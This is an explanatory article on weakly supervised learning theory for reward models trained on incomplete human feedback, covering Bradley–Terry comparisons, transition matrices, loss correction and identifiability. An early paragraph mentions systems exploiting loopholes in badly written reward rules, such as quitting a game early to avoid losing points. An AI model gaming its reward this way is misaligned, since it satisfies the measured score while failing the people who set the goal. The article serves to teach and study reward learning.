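# Weakly supervised learning theory and reward models trained on incomplete human feedback

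## What is a reward model, and what is incomplete feedback?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. AI developers use these scores to train a system to give answers that score well. The reward model learns to score answers from human judgements, usually from people who looked at two answers and picked the better one. Weakly supervised learning studies what a model can still learn when its training labels give only partial information about the right answer. It is relevant to reward models when the people judging the answers do not know which one is right.

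### From comparisons to a trained system

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. Traditionally a designer writes the rule that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. Systems also exploit loopholes in badly written rules, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011 two groups of researchers independently proposed inferring the objective from people's preferences between behaviours. Their idea grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is now a standard stage in training large language models.

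Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training sequence in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. It starts with a base model that has learned to continue text from a large corpus. Developers first train this model to imitate expert-written answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the policy (the system that produces the answers) responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. No person needs to look at these later responses. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this is much of the appeal of separating reward learning from policy training, because a limited set of labelled examples can train the reward model and the policy can then practise on unlabelled ones. The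 separation also means that a gap in the labellers' knowledge reaches the policy only through the scores, where it is hard to see.

Fitting the reward model requires some link between scores and choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. One way to derive the formula is to assume that a labeller perceives each score with some random error and picks the answer whose perceived score is higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of choosing A is exactly the logistic function σ of A's lead in score.

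For a dataset of comparisons, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities, one factor for each choice that a labeller made:

L(r) = ∏ σ(r(xᵢ, winnerᵢ) − r(xᵢ, loserᵢ)).

Training searches for the reward function that maximises this product, which in practice means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). The penalty on a comparison is about 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the loser two points higher. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so comparisons do not fully determine the reward function.

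The policy is then trained to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference policy is usually the model before this stage, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by e², or about 7.4, so a scoring error of one point has a large effect on what the system does.

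Developers can score some tasks without a learned reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run generated code against tests. Open-ended questions, creative writing and long interactions with tools often have no such check, so developers use learned reward models, whose scores are proxies for what people want.

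### Why the evaluator may not know

Zeng and colleagues illustrate preference data with two replies to a student who asks how to handle an email from a professor about a late assignment. One reply suggests an apology and a new deadline, and the other tells the student to say they were busy. Anyone can judge that pair, but others are harder. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. This is an example of what researchers call scalable oversight, the general problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

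Someone who cannot judge an answer's substance may still prefer one answer to another. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, suggest that a novice might assess a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician would ask whether it gets the urgency right and whether its confidence fits the evidence. They draw on older research into expertise and offer this as an illustration, not a measurement. If labellers reliably prefer longer answers, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices will give longer answers higher rewards.

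Hiring doctors helps only up to a point. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 20% of them on average, while Microsoft's system MAI-DxO, running on an OpenAI model, correctly diagnosed 80%. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, also reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. These figures measure accuracy at finding a diagnosis, and checking one that somebody else proposes may be easier. Still, a physician who would solve only one such case in five is an unreliable judge of which of two proposed diagnoses is better.

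In the HealthBench dataset, physicians decide whether an AI model's health answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the grades, so a few unusual graders do not explain the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from what the physicians were given to read, and a fuller case description might help more than adding a third physician. Agreement in the other 77.5% of cases does not prove that the physicians were right, because at least half of all cases had only two graders, who could have made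 the same mistake.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the difficulty to specialisation. Experts in harder fields are more narrowly specialised, so there may be no single person who can answer a question that spans several specialties. In the paper's example, a cardiologist can say only that a case is unrelated to the heart, but that judgement is still useful.

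### Four kinds of incomplete feedback

Take one hard question. A woman of 58 has had fever, night sweats and weight loss for six weeks and is now short of breath. An AI system proposes four diagnoses:

- A, an infected heart valve
- B, lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system
- C, tuberculosis
- D, lupus, an autoimmune disease

Exactly one is correct. Suppose it is B, and no evaluator knows this at first. Feedback may take any of these forms.

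| What the evaluator can do | What goes on record | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Only reject | A cardiologist: "not A" | Complementary label |
| Only narrow down | A general physician: "B or C" | Partial label |
| Only sometimes mark a success | A clinician ticks B if a biopsy happens to confirm it; every other answer stays blank | Positive-unlabeled (PU) data |
| Judge only the whole | An audit: 13 of the system's 20 diagnoses last month were right | Label proportion |

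A complementary label marks one option as incorrect. It does not convert easily into the comparisons that reward models are usually trained on. If B is the correct answer, C and D are as wrong as A, so the label "not A" does not justify scoring C above A.

A partial label is a set of candidates that contains the correct one. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) gives this as the basic assumption of the setting. It is a strict requirement for the evaluator, since a physician who wrote "C or D" when neither was correct would violate it. With four options, A to D, "not A" and "B, C or D" are logically equivalent, but the two literatures make different assumptions about how an evaluator comes to report one set rather than another.

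In positive and unlabeled (PU) data, some positives are labeled, and everything else may be positive or negative. Bekker and Davis (2018) use medical records as an example in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. A record lists the diseases that doctors diagnosed but seldom the ones a patient does not have, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. Approvals of AI answers can be incomplete in the same way, since an answer may lack approval only because nobody evaluated it.

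A label proportion gives the share of positives in a group, called a bag, but not the individual labels. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an election in which each region publishes its totals but keeps individual ballots secret. If a bag consisted of the four diagnoses above, the proportion would be one in four for every patient, so a model would learn nothing from it. A bag of twenty cases is more useful because its share of positives can vary from month to month.

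The ordinary comparison is already a weak label in this sense. *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists pairwise comparisons among the standard forms of weak supervision, since they rank two examples without showing whether either is good. Wang and colleagues illustrate the appeal with another medical case, in which doctors find it hard to put an exact probability on a patient having a disease but much easier to estimate how far two patients differ in risk.

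### Loss, risk, identifiability and consistency

A loss is a number for how bad one prediction is, like the penalties of 0.13 and 2.13 above. The risk of a model f is its expected loss over the whole distribution of examples,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where x is the input, y the true label and ℓ the loss. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, because nobody has every example. Ordinary supervised learning replaces it with the average loss on a training set. Weak labels take away even that option, since the average needs y. Much of the theory consists of ways to rebuild the risk from the labels that evaluators do supply.

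A problem is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the given kind of feedback would be compatible with only one objective. A method is consistent if it converges to the best model for the true objective as the data grow. Without identifiability, no method can be consistent in general, but identifiability does not guarantee that any particular method is consistent.

The four diagnoses give a small case, with arithmetic from Yin and colleagues. Suppose the AI system picks the correct diagnosis for 70% of such questions. For each question, a specialist has ruled out one wrong option, and each of the three wrong options was equally likely to be the one. A tempting way to measure the system's accuracy is to count how often it avoids the rejected option. A correct pick always avoids it. A wrong pick avoids it two times in three, because it can coincide with any of three equally likely rejections.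 The count therefore settles at

0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

Asking a million more questions would still give an avoidance rate of about 90%, and even a system that was wrong every time would score 67%. But we can calculate the accuracy from the avoidance rate. If q is the avoidance rate and a is the accuracy, then q = a + (1 − a) × 2/3, so a = 3q − 2, which gives 0.7 here. Accuracy is identifiable because each value of q corresponds to exactly one value of a. The corrected count is therefore a consistent estimator of accuracy, while the plain count is inconsistent.

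Training a model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose clinicians tick a random half of all correct answers, and one type of answer is correct 80% of the time, so it gets ticked 40% of the time. A model that treats unticked answers as wrong learns the 40% and classes such answers as more likely wrong than right. Bekker and Davis show that dividing the tick rate by the fraction of correct answers that get ticked, here one half, corrects this if the fraction is known. If it isn't, a 40% tick rate could equally mean that the answers are correct 80% of the time and clinicians tick half of the correct ones, or that they are correct 40% of the time and clinicians tick all of the correct ones. Collecting more ticks can't distinguish these cases, so the true rate of correct answers is not identifiable.

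### Saving money and lacking knowledge

Researchers took up weak labels mainly to save annotation costs. In *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017), Ishida, Niu and colleagues called collecting labelled data a critical bottleneck. They proposed complementary labels so that an annotator could reject one class instead of searching a long list for the right one. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) described true labels as expensive, time-consuming "and sometimes impossible" to collect. Label proportions, by contrast, often arise because someone withholds existing individual labels for privacy.

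When cost is the only obstacle, a team can usually afford a small set of true labels. Even a small set is very useful, because the team can test the finished model on it or use it to estimate the transition matrix, which describes how weak labels arise from true ones. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier consistent methods for complementary labels either assumed that every wrong class was equally likely to be named or needed true labels to estimate that matrix. If evaluators lack the knowledge to give a true label, the small set may not exist, and the team then has to rely on assumptions it can't check against true labels.

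The two motives partly overlap. Yin and colleagues send each question to one randomly chosen specialist, who accepts or rejects the option from their own field. A hospital could get the true label by paying all four specialists to answer every question, at four times the price, since three would reject their option and one would confirm it. Paying for more answers doesn't help when no specialist can judge one of the options, or when the answer depends on how several fields interact, because a second cardiologist, for example, would only repeat that the answer is not A.

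## When can weak labels reveal the true objective at all?

Researchers usually write their assumptions about how weak labels arise as a transition matrix, a table giving the probability that each true label produces each weak label. They can then use linear algebra to check whether the weak labels determine the true objective.

### The transition matrix and its rank

If a blood test excludes lupus in the earlier example of the woman with fever, night sweats and weight loss, three diagnoses remain: an infected heart valve (A), lymphoma (B) and tuberculosis (C). Many other patients have the same recorded findings, but they do not all have the same disease. We write η (eta) for the true shares of A, B and C among these patients. A reward model that scored each diagnosis by its probability of being correct would need exactly these shares.

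For each patient, a specialist rejects one of the two wrong diagnoses, with an even chance for each. The transition matrix T then looks like this:

| | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not A" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "not B" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "not C" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A patient with B or C has an even chance of producing "not A", so the frequency of "not A" is half of B's share plus half of C's. The same reasoning works for every row, and together the rows give

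p = Tη,

where p lists the frequencies of the weak labels. To recover η from p, we have to undo the multiplication by T. The inverse of this T has −1 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Suppose that specialists say "not A" for 10% of these patients, "not B" for 40% and "not C" for 50%. Then:

- share of A = −0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.8
- share of B = 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.2
- share of C = 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0

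The result also makes sense without matrices. Specialists reject A for half of the patients who do not have it, so a rejection rate of 10% means that 20% do not have it. By the same logic, no diagnosis can have a true rejection rate above 50%. If the observed rate for any diagnosis were above 50% in a sample too large for chance to explain it, the team would know that its T was wrong without seeing any true labels.

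T need not be square. If evaluators report sets of candidates from three classes, T has three columns and seven rows, one for each possible set. Recovering η requires a left inverse of T, a matrix R for which RT is the identity, so that Rp = RTη = η. Such a matrix exists exactly when T has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. R = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ is then one left inverse. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (Van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) calls such a T "reconstructible", and *Proper losses for learning from partial labels* (Cid-Sueiro, 2012) gives the same condition for sets of candidates.

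The condition is also necessary if the method has to work for every possible η. If the columns of T are linearly dependent, some non-zero vector v satisfies Tv = 0. Each column of T adds up to 1, so the entries of v add up to 0. Adding a small multiple of v to equal class shares therefore gives a different set of shares that still adds up to 1, and T turns both sets into the same weak-label frequencies. Van Rooyen and Williamson noted in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) that different true class shares can then produce identical data.

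### Backward and forward correction

In practice, few prompts occur often enough for anyone to count rejections prompt by prompt. The team therefore has to train one model on all the prompts, and it can build T into the training in two standard ways.

Backward correction changes the loss. Write ℓ_A, ℓ_B and ℓ_C for the losses that a prediction would incur if the truth were A, B or C. The expected loss is ηᵀℓ, the average of the three weighted by their true shares. Substituting η = Rp gives

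ηᵀℓ = (Rp)ᵀℓ = pᵀ(Rᵀℓ).

The right-hand side is an average over weak labels, which the team has, so the entries of Rᵀℓ work as a corrected loss with one value for each weak label. In the example, the corrected loss for "not A" is ℓ_B + ℓ_C − ℓ_A. For K classes and a uniformly drawn wrong label, by the same algebra, the corrected loss is the sum of all K losses minus K − 1 times the loss of the rejected class. The subtraction makes some corrected losses negative, which causes problems when a flexible model fits a finite sample.

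Forward correction leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. If the model assigns probabilities f(x) to the true classes, it implicitly assigns probabilities Tf(x) to the weak labels, and training compares those with the label that came in:

loss = −log [Tf(x)]ᵢ, where i is the observed weak label.

This loss is lowest on average when Tf(x) = p. Since p = Tη and the columns of T are linearly independent, that happens only when f(x) = η.

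Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, proved a guarantee for each method, and the guarantees differ. Backward correction is risk-consistent: for any model, good or bad, the expected corrected loss equals the true risk. Forward correction is only classifier-consistent: its best model is the right one, but its value for any other model is not that model's risk. Two imperfect predictions for the patients above show the difference, with log loss and true shares of (0.8, 0.2, 0):

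| Predicted shares of A, B, C | True expected loss | Backward-corrected | Forward-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.955 |
| 0.85, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.952 |

The prediction of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 is better, but only backward correction ranks it first. A team using forward correction to choose between just these two models would pick the worse one, however many rejections it collected. The problem disappears if the model can represent the true shares exactly, as a large network nearly can.

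Forward correction still often performs better in experiments. Patrini and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, and relabelled 60% of the images in five classes as a similar class, such as cats as dogs. They knew T because they had introduced the errors themselves. A 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy without correction, 74.3% with backward correction and 87.6% with forward correction, compared with 90.1% when trained on clean labels. These are single runs, but the pattern recurs across most of their datasets when the noise is heavy. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting T, or the drastic change this makes to the loss, makes optimisation harder.

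Forward correction also has a weakness with finite data. In the example, the average forward loss over the whole population cannot fall below 0.943, because even a perfect model cannot predict the random part of the rejections. But a network can push its training loss below that minimum by memorising the training labels. *Label Noise* (2023) therefore proposes a lower bound on the loss during training.

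### The cost of a nearly singular matrix

A matrix can have an inverse and still be of little use. Suppose that the specialist now names one diagnosis per patient. It is the right one with probability 1 − σ, and otherwise one of the two wrong ones at random. T has 1 − σ on the diagonal and σ/2 elsewhere, so uniform rejections are the case σ = 1, where the named diagnosis is always wrong. The frequency with which specialists name diagnosis i is

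pᵢ = σ/2 + (1 − 3σ/2) ηᵢ.

Solving for ηᵢ means dividing by 1 − 3σ/2, which magnifies any sampling error in pᵢ. The following figures assume 1,000 patients with the same findings and a true share of 0.8.

| Chance that the named diagnosis is right | Sampling error multiplied by | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 2 | 0.019 |
| 40% | 10 | 0.15 |
| 34% | 100 | 1.5 |
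| 33⅓% | no inverse exists | none |

Specialists who are always wrong are far more informative than specialists who are right 40% of the time. When specialists are right exactly one time in three, the diagnosis they name is unrelated to the truth and all the columns of T are equal. Just above one in three, the estimate is unbiased but useless, because its standard error of 1.5 is larger than the entire range of possible shares, from 0 to 1. Backward correction has the same problem during training. At 40%, the inverse has 7 on the diagonal and −3 elsewhere, so single labels produce very large positive and negative losses. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which adds some bias but makes the correction more stable.

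Van Rooyen and Williamson worked out how many more labels a team needs. For a finite set of N candidate models, minimising the backward-corrected loss on n weak labels gives an expected excess risk of at most

M √(2 log N / n),

where M is the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. The same bound holds for true labels with the original loss. Weak labels therefore leave the rate of learning at 1/√n and only raise the constant. If the loss simply counts errors, M is 1 for true labels and 2 for rejections among three classes, so matching the bound takes four times as many rejections.

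A better algorithm might need fewer labels, but there is a limit. Van Rooyen and Williamson define the "clarity" of T as the largest fraction of the difference between two true distributions that remains in the weak labels. For three-way rejections, clarity is one half. They show that the standard lower bound on any algorithm's error with n weak labels is at least as high as the bound with n × clarity true labels. By these bounds, a true label is worth between two and four rejections. Their rule for spending an annotation budget is to buy the kind of label with the lowest price × M². By that rule, a rejection is the better purchase if it costs less than a quarter as much as a true label.

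### One form for many kinds of feedback

*Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) expresses fifteen kinds of weak supervision in this matrix form, including rejections, candidate sets, positive and unlabeled data, and pairwise comparisons. It then uses the matrices to rederive the corrected losses that earlier papers had found separately.

In some of these settings, the matrix mixes groups of examples instead of labels. With positive and unlabeled data, a team has a sample of positives and a sample of the whole population. If a share π of the population is positive, then

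- marked sample = 1 × positives + 0 × negatives
- unlabeled sample = π × positives + (1 − π) × negatives.

The matrix is invertible whenever the class prior π is below 1, but its entries contain π, so a team can use the inverse only if it knows π. Every entry also depends on π in the matrix for pairwise comparisons, where each pair rules out only the case in which the first example is negative and the second is positive.

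Chiang and Sugiyama also describe a method, the "marginal chain", that works even if the matrix has no inverse. It replaces the loss for each weak label with an average of the true-label losses, weighted by the probability of each true label given the weak label and the example. The identity is always valid, but its weights depend on η, which is what the team is trying to learn. In *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) handle a similar circularity with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden labels from the current model and refitting the model to those guesses. They reported better average results than the previous best methods in eleven settings, some with labels on whole groups. However, better fitting cannot add information that the labels lack, for example when T is rank-deficient.

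### When T lacks rank

Suppose that an internist can tell only whether a patient has an infection. Infected heart valves (A) and tuberculosis (C) are both infections, so their columns are identical. If the internist says "infection" for 80% of patients, then B's share is 20%, but the other 80% could be any mixture of A and C. Expectation-maximisation would not help, because a model initialised with a 3:1 ratio of A to C will divide each "infection" label in that ratio and arrive at the same ratio after refitting.

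Even when T loses rank, a weighted sum of the true shares is recoverable if its weights are a linear combination of the rows of T. B's share and the total for A and C both meet this condition.

Adding a different kind of evaluator can recover the missing information. A cardiologist who can say only whether the heart is the cause cannot separate B from C. But the cardiologist's reports give A's share, and the internist's reports give the combined share of A and C, so subtracting one from the other gives C's share. The two doctors don't need to see the same patients, as long as patients are assigned to them at random. A second internist would add only rows like the ones already in T.

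### When nobody knows T

*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) calls knowledge of the corruption process "a strong requirement". Cid-Sueiro states that weak labels alone are generally not enough to estimate the corruption matrix.

The rejection frequencies of 10%, 40% and 50% imply different disease shares depending on how specialists choose which diagnosis to reject. Under uniform rejection, the shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. Suppose instead that specialists still never reject the true diagnosis but favour some wrong ones over others. For patients with A they reject B 87.5% of the time, for patients with B they reject C 90% of the time, and for patients with C they choose evenly. True shares of 40%, 50% and 10% would then produce the same rejection frequencies. The most common disease would be B instead of A, and no number of further rejections would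 reveal the difference. Changing the loss would not help either. Cid-Sueiro shows that a model trained with a wrong matrix converges to the same wrong probabilities under every strictly proper loss, meaning any loss, such as log loss, that only the true probabilities minimise.

One remedy is to estimate T from "perfect examples". Patrini and colleagues observe that if an example certainly belongs to class A, its weak labels follow A's column of T. To find such examples without knowing them in advance, they train a network on the noisy labels and pick the example to which it gives the highest probability for each class. The network's predicted probabilities for that example then serve as the class's column of T. On film reviews with two classes and heavy noise, forward correction scored 84.2% with the estimated matrix and 84.7% with the true one, against 71.4% without correction. On CIFAR-100,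 which has a hundred classes and few images of each, the true matrix gave 68.4% and the estimate 15.9%, slightly worse than the 17.1% without correction. The method also requires perfect examples, and it is doubtful that they exist for questions that are hard because no case is clear-cut.

If a team has some true labels, van Rooyen and Williamson suggest covering the plausible matrices with a finite grid, training one model for each matrix in the grid, and keeping the model that does best on the true labels.

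A single loss sometimes works for a whole family of matrices. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, A, B and C, and specialists sometimes name the correct one and otherwise reject one of the wrong ones at random. A team can use the ordinary loss ℓ_A when a specialist names A, and ℓ_B + ℓ_C − ℓ_A when a specialist says "not A". For a patient with A, the two possible rejections give ℓ_A + ℓ_C − ℓ_B and ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ_C, which average to ℓ_A. The expected loss is therefore correct no matter how often specialists name the answer, even if that frequency depends on the disease. Cid-Sueiro uses this loss as an example and gives a general recipe for constructing others. The recipe cannot cover missing labels whose unknown frequency differs by class, or single labels with unknown error rates.

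Less ambitious goals also place weaker conditions on the matrix. Suppose a team ignores T and trains on both surviving diagnoses as if each were correct. A survives 90% of the rejections in the example, B 60% and C 50%, so the model converges to probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. These probabilities are wrong, but they rank the diagnoses correctly. *Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels* (Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez, 2014) gives the general condition. For correct probabilities, RT must be a positive multiple of the identity, where R is now whatever matrix the team uses to turn true-label losses into weak-label ones. For a correct ranking, RT may also have a constant added to every entry of a column. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for the training objective in the previous section, which depends on the size of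 the gaps between scores. Here the gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.15, so the policy would favour A much less than it should.

### When T varies with the example

Using a single matrix T assumes that evaluators treat every case of a class alike. Patrini and colleagues call this an approximation of real-world errors. Their one test on naturally mislabelled data used Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with noisy labels. They estimated T from 50,000 images that had both a noisy and a curated label. Forward correction raised accuracy only modestly, from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 curated labels alone gave 75.2%, and forward correction followed by training on the curated labels gave 80.4%.

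With two classes the algebra is short. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) lets both error rates depend on the example x. Let a(x) be the chance that an evaluator rejects a good answer and b(x) the chance that an evaluator approves a bad one. If η(x) is the probability that the answer is good, then

approval rate = (1 − a(x)) η(x) + b(x) (1 − η(x)),

and therefore

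η(x) = (approval rate − b(x)) / (1 − a(x) − b(x)).

Where the two error rates add up to 1, the approval rate does not depend on quality, so the labels for those examples are worthless. Elsewhere, a team that knew both rates for each example could correct for them example by example. Usually the team knows at best an average, and correcting by the average creates a new error.

Suppose short and long answers are equally good, with 80% of each correct. Evaluators misjudge 5% of short answers and 45% of long ones, and these rates are the same for correct and incorrect answers. They will approve 77% of the short answers and 53% of the long ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average error rate is 25%, and correcting with that figure gives estimates that 104% of short answers and 56% of long ones are correct. A reward model trained this way would score short answers higher although they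 are no better. The evaluators have no preference for short answers; they find long ones harder to judge. Evaluators with mistaken beliefs about what makes an answer good pose a further problem.

### Separation: learning with a partly known T

Most teams know something about T but don't know it exactly. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) develops a condition for this situation, called separation. *Learning Structured Models with Weak Supervision* (Wang, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, bases a general theory on separation and describes separation as measuring both the learner's prior knowledge and how informative the weak label is.

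The team begins with the set of all matrices that it considers possible, which may vary with the example. For an example x and a true class i, each matrix in the set predicts some distribution of weak labels. Call the collection of these distributions Dᵢ(x). The separation degree is

γ = the smallest KL divergence between any member of Dᵢ(x) and any member of Dⱼ(x),

taken over all examples and all pairs of different classes. If γ is above zero, the team can learn the true classifier by choosing the classifier and the matrix that together best predict the weak labels. The error bound shrinks as γ grows. If γ is zero, there are possible matrices and populations for which learning becomes arbitrarily difficult. The theorem also requires the classifiers and matrices under consideration to be simple enough for averages over a sample to approach the true averages.

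A blood test might come back positive for 10% of patients with disease A, 50% with B and 90% with C. T then has three columns but only two rows, so it cannot have full column rank and has no left inverse. The three classes are still separated, with γ at about 0.37, and Wang, Ning and Roth use this matrix to show that learning is still possible. This works because they assume that the true label is a fixed function of the recorded findings. Patients with the same record then all have the same disease, so if 50% of them test positive, that disease must be B. Without the assumption, the same rate could come from a group in which half the patients have A and half have C.

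The classes can also be separated when the team does not know the exact positive rates. For example, the team might know only that the test is positive for under 30% of patients with A, 40% to 60% of those with B and over 70% of those with C. These ranges do not overlap, so the classes remain separated. If the ranges for A and B overlapped, the same positive rate could come from either disease.

For rejections, this removes the need to know the specialists' habits. Suppose they never reject the true diagnosis and reject each wrong one at least 10% of the time. The true classifier then never picks a rejected diagnosis, while any other classifier does so on at least 10% of the cases it gets wrong. It is therefore enough to choose the classifier that picks rejected diagnoses least often, and no matrix is needed. The previous section showed that the same count overstates a system's accuracy,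 so this is another case of classifier consistency without risk consistency. Wang, Ning and Roth prove a more general version that allows mistakes, as long as the true label is rejected less often than any other label, by some fixed margin, on every example.

Knowing how evaluators compare in accuracy can also be enough. Suppose two annotators judge answers as good or bad, each with an unknown error rate that is the same for all answers. Neither is informative alone, because an answer that an annotator calls good 80% of the time could be a good one judged with a 20% error rate or a bad one judged with an 80% error rate. But suppose the team also knows that the first annotator is more accurate by some minimum margin. If the first calls an answer good 90% of the time and the second does so 70% of the time, the answer must be good. If it were bad, their error rates would be 90% and 70%, and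 the first annotator would be the less accurate one. This argument works only if the team records who gave each label. Wang, Ning and Roth show that pooling labels without names can destroy separation even when each annotator's labels have it.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each case has a fixed true label. In the earlier example of specialists with habits, patients with identical records had different diseases, and we could not tell from the rejections whether A or B was more common. This was true even though the specialists did all that the argument about rejections requires of them, never rejecting a true diagnosis and rejecting every wrong one at least 10% of the time. A team therefore has to judge whether the record determines one right answer to each of its questions or leaves the answer partly to chance.

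## What do comparisons between answers reveal about the reward?

The matrix argument carries over to comparisons, with rewards in place of class shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B, log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)), equal r(A) − r(B). Three answers to one prompt therefore give three linear equations:

| | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
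| Log-odds of B over C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Log-odds of A over C | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each row adds up to 0, so adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the log-odds unchanged. With rewards of (2, 1, 0), labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. The percentages are the same with rewards of (7, 6, 5). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. No other change to the rewards preserves the log-odds, because once we set r(C), the second row gives r(B) and the first gives r(A).

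The third row is the sum of the first two, so nobody has to compare A with C. A chain of comparisons only has to link every answer to every other. A finite sample must meet a stricter condition, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as a strongly connected comparison graph. This means that however we split the answers into two groups, at least one answer in each group must have beaten an answer in the other. If A wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as r(A) grows, so no finite value maximises it. When pairs are chosen at random from n items, each item needs comparisons with roughly log n others for all the estimates to become accurate together, according to results summarised in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026).

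Preference datasets for language models, by contrast, typically contain a single comparison for any two answers, so nobody can count how often one would beat the other (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*). The reward model has to pool comparisons across similar prompts, and its scores mean little for answers unlike any that labellers compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) adds that existing consistency theory does not directly cover a neural network that scores every combination of prompt and answer. Identifiability thus describes what unlimited data would reveal about the reward, and a particular trained network may learn much less.

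### What the labellers' errors reveal

So far the size of the labellers' errors was known. Suppose instead that it is some unknown number s, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s).

Rewards of (2, 1, 0) with s = 1 and rewards of (4, 2, 0) with s = 2 now give the same choice probabilities. If labellers never make mistakes, comparisons reveal even less, because they show only the order of the rewards.

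| What the team knows about the labellers | Rewards that fit as well as (2, 1, 0) | What the comparisons determine |
|---|---|---|
| The form and scale of their noise | (7, 6, 5) | Differences between rewards |
| The form of their noise but not its scale | (4, 2, 0) | Ratios of those differences |
| They never make mistakes | (100, 1, 0) | The order |

Labelling mistakes make comparisons more informative because they reveal the size of the reward gap between two answers. A perfect labeller always picks the better answer, so their choices are the same whether the gap is tiny or huge. A fallible labeller picks the worse answer more often when the gap is small, so the rate of mistakes shows how large the gap is.

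Inferring rewards accurately from comparisons requires the right assumption about the noise in labellers' choices. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) warns that assuming the wrong link between rewards and choices can bias the inferred rewards. For example, suppose labellers follow Bradley–Terry on most comparisons but choose at random on one in five. They pick the better answer 68.5% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and 89.5% of the time when it is 5. A Bradley–Terry fit to each pair would estimate these gaps as 0.78 and 2.1, shrinking the large gap far more than the small one. Kallus develops methods that learn a policy without assuming a particular link.

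A team could notice the problem with three answers but not with two, because any choice frequency strictly between 0 and 1 fits the model perfectly when there are only two answers. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the fitted log-odds of 0.78 for each pair imply that A should beat C 82.5% of the time, but these labellers choose A only 80.5% of the time. Detecting this difference takes many judgements of the same three answers.

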